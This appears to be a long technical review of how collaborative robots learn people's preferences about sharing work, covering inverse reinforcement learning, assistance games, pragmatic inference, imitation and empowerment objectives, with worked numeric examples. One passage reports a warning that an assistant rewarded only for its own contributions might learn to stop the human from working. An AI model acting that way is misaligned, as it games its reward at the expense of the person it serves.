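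Bhat and colleagues say their task has no "true" reward function. They tested whose weights the robot should use. Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 search sites. In one mission, the robot assumed the person shared its weights. In another, it learned the person's weights but used them only to predict behaviour and trust. In the remaining mission, it also based its recommendations on the learned weights. Participants trusted the robot most and agreed with it most often in this mission.

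This is some evidence for giving the person's priorities more weight, but Bhat and colleagues had no particular basis for the robot's own weights. They set them from a uniform distribution, so the experiment didn't test a robot whose weights differed from the person's for good reason. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), used earlier participants' data to give the robot a more informed starting belief in one experiment and kept the uniform starting belief in the other.

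### What a preference can be about

A person may have preferences about their own part of the work, the robot's part, or the collaboration as a whole. A preference about their own part, such as wanting to carry the glasses, can be modeled with only the human's action as input, as in ICPL. Modeling a preference about the robot's part, such as wanting it to keep its fingers out of mugs, requires the robot's action. Modeling a preference about the collaboration may require both. For example, someone might be happy to reach into the rack, and happy for the robot to do so, but not at the same time.

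The person's distrust in the original dishwasher example is about the robot's part in the task. Treating it as a contribution preference works if either the person or the robot has to move each item, because the robot then avoids the glass exactly when the person takes it.

The translation fails for someone who dislikes carrying glasses but doesn't trust the robot with them. Human B prefers plates, so plan Y, in which the robot carries the glass, scores higher, 15 to 11. If B would also lose 5 points from worrying about the robot carrying it, plan Y would fall to 10 and plan X would be better. ICPL's human term doesn't include that worry. Zhao and colleagues recognise this limitation and say that the human's reward function would need other agents' actions as input.

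The next state, s′, can partly solve the problem. If the glass is gone and the person didn't take it, the robot must have, and R_h could penalize that outcome. The clearing task doesn't do this, because each of the human's values is tied to one of the human's own actions.

People often combine these preferences when they can say what they want. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants made figures with a robot. One participant said, "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one", which covers both partners' parts. Another told the robot to do the upper part of a tree, without mentioning their own part. An ICPL robot could learn that the first person wants to work on the right figure. If the second person would be equally happy doing any other part of the tree, their request is only about the robot's work, and ICPL's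 human term can't represent it.

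## How this differs from learning the reward of a person who acts alone

The standard way to learn what someone wants is to collect examples of their behaviour, fit a reward function to them, and then have the robot maximise that reward. The examples can be demonstrations, as in most IRL, or choices between two recordings of a robot at work. The usual model of such choices has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with whole recordings in place of single actions. If one recording has a total reward of 3 and the other 2, the person picks the better one with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), or 0.73.

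This approach lets the designer collect the examples once, reuse them for other robots, and check the fitted reward before the robot acts. Good algorithms exist for both fitting a reward and maximising it. If learning finishes before the robot starts work, separating it from acting does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will get no further evidence should act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and a separate learning step can supply that average.

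Suppose the designer films human C from the plate-and-glass example, who would slightly rather carry the glass than the plate. C unloads the dishwasher alone, so C carries both. The designer may learn from the film which item C likes to move first, but not which one C would leave to somebody else, because a contribution preference is about sharing work and C has nobody to share it with.

Maximising the fitted reward also causes problems. Human A strongly prefers the glass, so a robot that adopted A's reward as its own would grab the glass before A could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a robot can learn from people's behaviour that they want coffee, but shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. They consider this easy to solve by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. ICPL's human term has the same effect because it counts only the human's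 own actions.

### What changes when both are working

When C works with the robot, C's choices depend on the robot as well as on C's preferences. C takes the plate in the best team plan because the robot's gripper is better with the glass. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in two candidates, C's true rewards (4 for the plate, 5 for the glass) and the same values swapped, and assumes β = 1. If it models C as someone working alone, seeing C take the plate raises its belief in the swapped rewards to 0.73. If it models C as choosing between the two plans by their totals for the team, that belief rises only to 0.57, because a good teammate would probably take the plate under either candidate.

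The robot can also change what evidence it gets, for instance by taking the last plate, whereas it can't affect recordings made before it started. In their Minecraft task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warned of a worse version of this problem, which could be dangerous: the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

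*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that designers often collect demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what would help the learner. By contrast, when people explain a task to each other, they keep communicating throughout and respond to what they see.

Learning during the task also involves a tradeoff, because the same actions that teach the robot have to get the work done. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes each human action as both earning reward and signaling what the person wants. The action that earns the most reward is often a poor signal of the person's preferences.

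On the other hand, the robot may not need to learn very much. With one plate and one glass left, the plan depends only on whether the person gains more from having the glass than the robot's 2 points. The plan is the same whether C's gain is 1 or 1.9, so a robot trying to empty the rack well can stop learning there, while a learner trying to recover C's reward would keep trying to tell the two apart. Similarly, in the Minecraft task, the assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

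### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to show that a person may do better by teaching than by acting as they would alone. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot, which starts with a uniform belief over θ, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

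A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a greedy human, who considers only their own move, makes two staples. A robot that expects greedy behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the same robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

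| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | **51** |

By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 in reward, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. This demonstration is slightly false, since the human prefers staples, but it leads the robot to the better choice.

This works only for people who are close to indifferent. Making one of each always earns 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples, followed by the robot's 90, earns 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits the human should make one of each, whereas a greedy human does so only at exactly 0.5. The robot's responses remain optimal when the human plays this way, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

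A robot that already knew θ would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each at θ = 4/9 (about 0.444), just below the human's threshold. Between these two values, the gain from the better output is smaller than what the human would lose by signalling.

The gain is small on average. If θ is uniform, about 11% of people fall between the limits, and the average total rises from 69 to about 69.3. With other numbers, teaching could raise the average much more, or not at all.

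If a human acts as an expert working alone, the robot's best response is to infer the reward by IRL and then maximise it. Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that in some games, the human's best response to that robot is no longer to act as an expert working alone. They prove this with the paperclip game, since one example is enough.

The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are, or that people would find the right signal in them. To find it, the human has to know how the robot will interpret a choice to make one of each item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that two independent agents would need some way to arrive at matching policies, and leave that problem to later work. The game also involves little collaboration. The robot's action has no effect in the first round and the human's has none in the second, so the human teaches and then the robot works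 alone. Teaching helps even in this case, but the game doesn't show what happens when two partners get in each other's way.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also reports an experiment, now mainly of historical interest. A simulated human steered a path across a grid for half of the available time. The robot inferred a reward from that path, then used it to steer itself from a random square. The experiment tested 500 random reward functions, which depended on either 3 or 10 features of the grid. An expert path went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that square was. An instructive path, which the program chose partly to match the features the robot would look for, also visited other good areas. Instructive paths led to better results on every measure, including how much reward the robot later missed. However, the simulated human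 knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot was using, which few real people would know.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The robot missed out on the least reward when it expected a moderate level of rationality. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the human's path. If it expected near-perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show the robot which one was right.

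### The inference ceiling

Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* derived an exact limit of this kind for a robot that interprets its partner as someone working alone. In the block-building task, two blocks already stand in a stack. The person places one more block, then the robot places another, each either beside the stack or on top of it. The goal is either a wide shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

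Someone building the wide shape alone would have to start at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could start with either block, so a perfectly rational person would start at the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior belief in the wide shape, its belief after it sees a block placed at the side is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.2 on the wide shape rises to 0.33, and a prior of one third rises to one half. If the prior is below one third, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely after the clearest signal the person can give, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it with any move. A higher β doesn't help, because the formula already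 assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

The general bound depends on how many actions are equally good. Suppose a perfectly rational person working alone would have k best actions under the true goal, and all k are among the m best actions under a rival goal. If the robot's prior beliefs in the true and rival goals are b and b′, its belief in the true goal after one action can't exceed m·b / (m·b + k·b′). If k and m are equal, the action doesn't help the robot tell the two goals apart.

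The kitchen example has the same limit, since even a perfectly reliable person's first choice of a glass could only make "wants the glasses" and "does not mind" equally likely. Each further glass would double the odds in favor of "wants the glasses", raising its probability to two thirds after two glasses and 0.8 after three, as long as there were still plates to choose instead. The limit matters most when the robot's first mistake has serious consequences or the task is short, as in the block task, where the person gets only one try.

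A method called Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response addresses this. The robot first models a person who acts as if alone, and an IRL robot that responds to that person and sometimes makes mistakes. It then works out how a person who anticipated those responses would act, and assumes that its real partner reasoned this way. The person is "pedagogic" because they choose actions partly for what they will teach the robot, and the robot is "pragmatic" because it accounts for this.

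With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, the person would expect these scores:

| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | **0.68** | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | **1.76** |

Someone who wants the tall shape should now place their block on top, although working alone they would have had no reason to prefer either position. A block on top lets the imagined robot infer which shape they want, while a block at the side leaves it unsure. Only a person who wants the wide shape would then place a block at the side, and the robot can respond by placing its own block at the side. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the right shape rises to 1 from any prior. Unlike the signal in the paperclip game, this one doesn't reduce the reward, because the team can still earn the full 2 points.

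The paper compares the two robots' beliefs by calculation, without human participants, across a range of priors and values of β. As the assumed person becomes more rational, the IRL robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief passes one half and approaches 1.

How rational the person has to be depends heavily on the prior. By the paper's formulas, with the imagined robot's β still at 1, the human's β must be about 3 before the pragmatic robot favours the wide shape if the prior is 0.2, and about 270 if the prior is 0.01. In the second case, the two moves differ by less than 0.02 points for someone who wants the tall shape, and few people would notice that difference or act on it reliably.

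The remedy also depends on people actually reasoning this way. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, the robot's prior is correct, and nobody makes careless mistakes. This is how often each pair would build the right shape:

| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person chooses the telling move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who act as if alone, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot infers that they want the wide one. The paper acknowledges earlier criticism that pragmatic robots are sensitive to such errors, but argues that they give the person more control whether or not the model is accurate. Someone who wants the tall shape but gets the wide one can place their block on top next time. With the ordinary robot, someone who wants the wide shape never gets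 it, whatever they learn. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot for repeated work with the same person, but a weaker one for a single encounter with a stranger.

The guarantee covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. ICPL's clearing task doesn't qualify because it has 24 candidate preferences and four human actions, so a single action can't distinguish all the preferences. The method also requires the robot to see the person's action before it responds, which an ICPL robot can't do.

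### One policy that learns and acts

The argument so far concerns how the robot interprets the person. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), argue that the robot should also plan differently. On the podcast TalkRL in April 2022, Shah contrasted two designs. In the first, one module works out what the person wants and another acts on the result. In the second, which Shah calls assistance, a single policy does both, so the robot can plan with what it expects to learn later in mind.

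In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so it can make the crust, wait for her to get home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. If the crust takes an hour and Alice is an hour away, this saves an hour compared with learning her preference before starting. The two-module robot can't form this plan because it can no longer ask once its acting module takes over.

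A robot with a single policy also asks better questions, because it can choose them to suit the situations it is likely to face. In the two-module design, only the acting module has information about those situations. The module that learns Alice's reward might reasonably ask when she likes to eat dinner, but it might also ask what colour she would paint her house, even if the robot is unlikely to have to paint it, because both questions are about her preferences.

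The advantage most relevant to ICPL is that the robot can learn from a person's ordinary behaviour and use what it learns straight away. It might start by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which almost anyone would want. When it sees Alice gathering ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A standard IRL robot would watch her bake a whole pie and help only with the next one.

According to Shah, alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem. The acting module still can't plan around an answer it will get later, and the learning module still lacks information about which answers will matter. But if all the communication comes before any acting, the two designs are equivalent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result about averaging applies in this case, and a designer who can arrange the work this way can keep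 the simpler system.

Shah compares perfect versions of the two designs. The comparison shows what a robot should ideally do, which Shah acknowledged is intractable to compute in general. The argument concerns how the robot behaves after training, so it doesn't count against training with human feedback. A designer could use people's ratings to train a robot that bakes the crust before asking.

### When the human's policy is fixed and known

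Treating any of this as a two-player problem is open to a serious objection. If the person's policy is fixed and the robot knows it, the robot can treat the person as part of its environment, as Fern and colleagues did, and is then the only agent making decisions.

Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming*, tested this case, which they call Specified Orchestration. Their robot learned by asking a simulated human to choose between pairs of recorded team behaviours. In three driving tasks, the robot had to overtake the human's car in the lane the human preferred. In five other tasks, the human controlled some joints of a simulated walking or swimming body and the robot controlled the rest. They tested three algorithms designed for a single agent, with only slight changes. All three reached optimal performance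 when the human had one policy and the robot had full access to it.

The robot performed much worse without those conditions. In one test on the driving tasks, it had access to the human's actions for only half of the training, and its performance dropped sharply as soon as that access ended. It also did badly when it never had access. Even with full access, its performance fell when the human switched among three policies from one episode to the next.

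These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. When the robot had no access to the human's actions, the algorithms substituted random ones, and almost any learned model of the human would have been better. In the test with three policies, the robot had to find one policy that worked with all three. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that robots need an explicit model of their partner, but their results support the objection as much as they limit it, because single-agent methods worked well once the partner was predictable.

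But a problem with one decision-maker can still be very different from fitting a reward and then maximising it, because the robot still has to learn the person's hidden reward while working. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's policy in this way and then tried PPO, a widely used single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm.

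| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO could easily build a house when it had the plan. When the plan was hidden, placing blocks usually lost points, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think it failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depended on the human's actions.

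AssistanceZero trains separate predictions of the goal and of the human's next action, but it can still plan around what it will learn, which is the feature Shah cares about in a single policy. It can do this because its planner searches through possible futures that include the human's predicted actions, and its goal prediction changes with what has happened so far.

Knowing the person's policy is also a strong assumption. Because the robot doesn't know the person's reward, it has to know how they would act, and how they would respond to the robot, under every candidate reward. Recordings of the person working alone may not reveal this. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with a human assistant, and trained a model on each half. On the assisted sessions, the model trained on solo play had a prediction error of 2.15, against 2.06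 for the one trained on assisted play. The difference is small and comes from only 18 sessions. People seem to have built in much the same way with help as without it, at least in that task. But the hidden goal was a house, and there is more reason to expect a difference when the hidden preference is about who does what.

The other half of the assumption, that the policy stays fixed, fails if people are still finding out what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler with several slot machines. The person sees each payoff, but the robot sees only which option they chose. The study found that someone who does better alone can do worse with the robot's help than someone whose choices make the payoffs clearer to the robot.

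Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the assumption for both partners. In their game, the human and the assistant play many rounds, the human's preference can change from round to round, and both adjust their policies. With 24 preferences and four actions for each partner, there are 4²⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible pairs of policies. Even so, they give efficient algorithms for both partners that eventually earn, on average per round, at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

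Their solution keeps part of the single-agent setting, because the human's algorithm rarely changes policy. This gives the assistant time to catch up, and between changes it faces a nearly fixed partner. However, the human has to follow the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, which an ICPL robot doesn't. The preferences may change, but not in response to earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who stops trusting the robot to handle glasses after it has dropped one.

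## How this differs from passive imitation

A robot can also learn from people without inferring a reward. In passive imitation, the robot watches someone work without taking part, then does what that person did in each situation. It learns a policy, whereas IRL produces a reward function that the robot still has to plan with. The simplest form of passive imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a model on recorded pairs of states and actions to predict the action from the state. If a person facing one glass and one plate took the glass in 8 out of 10 recordings, the cloned policy takes the glass 80% of the time.

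With passive imitation, the designer doesn't have to write down a reward, model how the world responds, or assume that the person is roughly rational. *Learning to Assist* (2026) notes that large-scale imitation has already produced robots with a range of manipulation skills. Imitation may be enough for a job that the person did alone and the robot will also do alone, in much the same way.

### Copying a partner

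A robot that cloned the policy of someone who drinks coffee every morning would learn to pick up the full cup and drink it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem in IRL by having the robot maximise the person's reward, but a cloned policy contains no reward to maximise, so the designer would have to decide by hand which actions to copy. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches may also never show it where the backup supplies are, so the robot has nothing to copy when the coffee runs out.

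Copying also causes collisions. Suppose the 10 recordings show a person working alone, and that person now unloads the dishwasher with a robot that copies them. They choose at the same moment, and each takes the glass 80% of the time and the plate 20% of the time, so they reach for the same item 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A robot that always took the plate would collide with the person only 20% of the time.

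Complementing a partner sometimes means taking the same action, though. In Zhao and colleagues' clearing task, matching the person is correct for the two heavy objects, which need both partners, but wastes a turn on the light one. A recording of one person doesn't show which case applies. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticize coding assistants that work like autocomplete, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, not just predict or replace them.

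A cloned policy can also fail when a person changes partner. Suppose Human C switches from the plate to the glass after getting a new robot that is better with plates. If the new robot runs a policy cloned from the old one, it also reaches for the glass, because the recorded behaviour of both partners is out of date.

In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a robot learns its half of a two-robot task while a person stands in for the other robot. To stop it from relying on the person's clothing, skin colour or body shape, the designers replace the person in each training image with random colours, a blur or generated content. This helps the robot work with partners who look different, but not with partners who want a different share of the work.

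### Recordings of whole teams

Imitation is more likely to succeed if the recordings show two people working together. The robot can then copy the helper's role, including taking the plate when the other person reaches for the glass.

*Learning to Assist* applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Models trained naively on collaborative demonstrations sometimes committed to an action too early, drifted into situations that the recordings didn't cover, and failed. For example, a helper might wait to see which drawer the person opens before fetching a tool. If the robot guesses too soon, it may bring the wrong tool, a situation that recordings of a competent pair would rarely include.

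Laidlaw and colleagues measured how such errors build up. They compared models of a human Minecraft player on how well each predicted real players' actions and how quickly each built a house alone.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
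| Behaviour cloning plus search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The cloned model predicted individual actions best but progressed much more slowly than real players, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding a search for high-reward actions brought its speed close to theirs. Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model as the simulated human when training their assistant. Imitation therefore helped predict the person, but the assistant needed another way to choose its own actions.

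### Cross-training and types of partner

Earlier work recorded the helper's role without a second person. In Nikolaidis and Shah's cross-training, a person swaps roles with a drilling robot, and the person's drilling shows how they would like the robot to do it. Nikolaidis and colleagues later reported that this improved the team's fluency and people's trust in the robot. But the robot learns a separate model for each person, which can take many tedious rounds of training when the task is complex.

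Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, reduced this work by pooling people's demonstrations. Eighteen people each demonstrated the drilling three times. An algorithm grouped the 54 sequences by how often one action followed another, with a penalty for using more groups. It found two types. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place. When the researchers left out each person in turn and classified them from the others' data, the classification matched a human expert's label 96.5% of the time.

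The robot goes beyond imitation by using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward for each type of partner, then planning with a belief about which type its new partner is. In a simulation, partners were made increasingly likely to place a random screw instead of the next one in their recorded order. The type-based robot and a cross-trained robot performed about equally well when partners kept to the recorded order. As deviations increased, the cross-trained robot did worse, while the type-based robot was unaffected.

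The test favoured the type-based robot because the order of the screws did not depend on a person's type. The robot would find it harder to handle a new preference, such as placing and drilling screws two at a time, because it can only divide its belief between two types and this preference fits neither.

A learned reward transfers to a new robot body better than a cloned policy does. If the new robot drills more slowly, the "efficient" reward still describes the order the person wants, and the robot can make a new plan. A cloned policy works only if the new robot can perform the same actions with similar results. Neither approach accounts for the effort the work takes the new robot, which ICPL represents with a separate term.

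### AssistanceZero against imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study compares imitation with an assistance game in which only the human sees the plan of the house. The two players build in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types, including air. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

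The AssistanceZero network outputs probabilities for the assistant's actions, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. At each step of its search through possible futures, the assistant tries an action, samples a human action from its prediction, computes the new state and averages the reward over the possible houses it predicts. The network then learns to give higher probability to the actions that did best in the search, and it improves its predictions using data from completed steps.

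Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a location should contain brick. Placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better to do something else until the human's actions provide more evidence.

The assistant had to remember those actions to be useful. Without the layers that carry information from earlier steps, its net contribution fell from about 25% of the house to about zero. The search mattered only during training, as the trained network performed just as well when it chose actions directly.

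Laidlaw and colleagues built two imitation-based assistants for comparison. For the "pretrained" assistant, they trained a network to predict a simulated human's actions as it built 10,000 houses, without showing the network the plans. The assistant acted only when the network predicted the human's next action with high confidence. For the second assistant, they fine-tuned this network on recordings of an expert human assistant, trying 540 combinations of training settings. This was the best case for imitation, because the network learned from someone doing the assistant's job. All the assistants worked with the same simulated human on houses they hadn't seen in training.

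| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's building actions by 27%, compared with about 2% for the imitation-based assistants. Many more expert recordings might narrow the gap, since the existing ones covered only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as its designers could run.

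In a study, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way.

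In this game, a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, so the assistant would score well for building a roof that the person wanted to build themselves. For the assistant to learn contribution preferences, the game would need an extra reward term for the human's own actions.

### Helping without inferring a reward

In another approach, the robot tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions influence what happens next. It can do this without imitating a helper, inferring the person's reward or knowing what the person wants. Supporters of this approach point out that people may act against their own goals, change their minds or not know what they want, and that a robot with a slightly wrong reward can do harm.

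*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called effective empowerment:

E = expected sum of γᵗ · I(a_h ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_h is the human's action, s⁺ is a later state and γ is the discount factor. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. If a robot blocks the dishwasher so that nothing the person does changes the rack, the mutual information is zero. If the person is equally likely to choose either of two actions that lead to different states, it is 1 bit.

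The paper proves that if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the robot considers events far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least (e/β) · √E, so raising the person's empowerment, E, raises this guaranteed minimum. But the average is over a uniform distribution of possible rewards, which favours no state in advance. In a real kitchen, far more people want clean glasses in the cupboard than broken ones on the floor, and a robot that ignores this gives up useful information.

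The method was tested in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate how people play. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant did best in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant barely beat the random one in the first kitchen and did much worse in the last, so the experiment doesn't show how empowerment would compare with a reward-inference method that worked well.

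### Empowerment with one plate and one glass

Suppose one plate and one glass are left in the rack, and if both partners reach for the same item, neither gets it. The person can take the glass, take the plate or wait. Whatever the robot does, these three actions lead to three different states of the rack, so the person's greatest possible influence at this step is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The robot therefore can't use this number to choose between taking the glass, taking the plate and waiting.

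The problem gets worse when we look one step further ahead. If the person takes the glass, the robot's action determines how much influence the person can have at the next step.

| Robot's action | Left in the rack | Person's greatest influence at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plate | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Waits | The plate | 1 bit |
| Also reaches for the glass | Both items | 1.58 bits |

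A robot that maximised this influence would hinder the person, because an unfinished job leaves more choices. This happens partly because the small model leaves out what the person could do once the rack is empty. If the state included a free evening, finishing might score best.

The robot would still have no reason to prefer one split of the work over the other. If the designer added the robot's own costs, the robot would take the glass, which it handles better. That suits human B, who prefers plates, but not human A, who strongly prefers the glass. To treat A and B differently, the robot has to learn something about what each wants.

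The 2024 paper describes a related conflict. Having a child reduces a family's options for holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop the family from having a child.

### Newer versions

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising a person's empowerment, meaning their greatest possible influence, can leave them unable to reach any of their goals. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three steps to act. Under one robot policy, at each step they can flip one of seven switches that don't affect the goals, or do nothing. That gives 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under another policy, they can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none. That gives only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises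 empowerment would choose the policy with the switches.

They designed this example to show the failure. But in 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, empowerment had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score based on how reliably the person could reach their goals. Empowerment can therefore be a reasonable guide when most of the options matter to the person.

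*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases the objective on people's power to reach their possible goals, combined fairly across people and over time. The AI needs a model of how people would behave given each goal, but no belief about which goal they have. In the kitchen, two possible goals might be "the rack is empty after this step and I carried the glass" and the same for the plate. The robot would then have a reason to help, because waiting makes both goals impossible. But if the robot takes the plate, only the first goal is possible, and if it takes the glass, only the second is, so the objective still rates the two splits equally.

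Helping one person can also disempower others in the room. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one user in simulated grids containing movable boxes and a bystander. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. A kitchen robot could similarly reduce one person's influence by blocking their path while clearing another's.

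Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested an empowerment-based coding assistant with people in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. It takes human-written text and finds the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to write three and stop, because the fourth would lower the combined probability from 0.77 to 0.23. The assistant still imitates human text, but the empowerment rule determines how much it imitates.

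In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. This is good evidence for the method in programming, where people are usually glad to avoid typing predictable code. Contribution preferences are different, because a predictable action may be one the person wants to do themselves. For example, Human A takes the glass almost every time, so a kitchen robot following the same rule would take it before Human A could.

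## Inferring preferences from a partner's actions

Suppose a person and a robot are emptying a dish rack that holds a heavy pot, which they can only lift together, and a glass, which the person can put away alone. The person takes the glass. They may prefer the glass, or they may prefer the pot but expect no help with it. The robot can't interpret the choice without assuming something about what the person expected it to do.

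### Three models of the person

In this example, each item put away earns the team 2 points, the robot has no preference of its own, and the person's individual reward counts only if their item moves. The robot can go for the pot, go for the glass, or wait. The table uses invented numbers to show the team's reward for one step under two candidate preferences.

| Person's reward for pot / glass | Person goes for | If the robot makes the best reply | Average over the robot's three actions |
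|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 1 | Pot | **6** | 2.67 |
| 4 / 1 | Glass | 3 | **3** |
| 1 / 4 | Pot | 3 | 1.67 |
| 1 / 4 | Glass | **6** | **6** |

A partner who expects the robot to respond with its best action reaches for the item they prefer, so taking the glass shows that they prefer it. But a partner who expects the robot to act at random takes the glass whichever item they prefer, because reaching for the pot usually wastes the step. If the robot assumes its partner is of this second kind and never makes mistakes, it learns nothing from the choice.

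Zhao and colleagues call these the optimistic human and the expected-reward human. With R(a_r, a_h) for the composite team reward of one step, averaged over the possible next states, the two models are:

Optimistic: P(a_h) ∝ exp(β · max R(a_r, a_h)), taking the maximum over the robot's actions

Expected: P(a_h) ∝ exp(β · mean R(a_r, a_h)), taking the mean over the robot's actions

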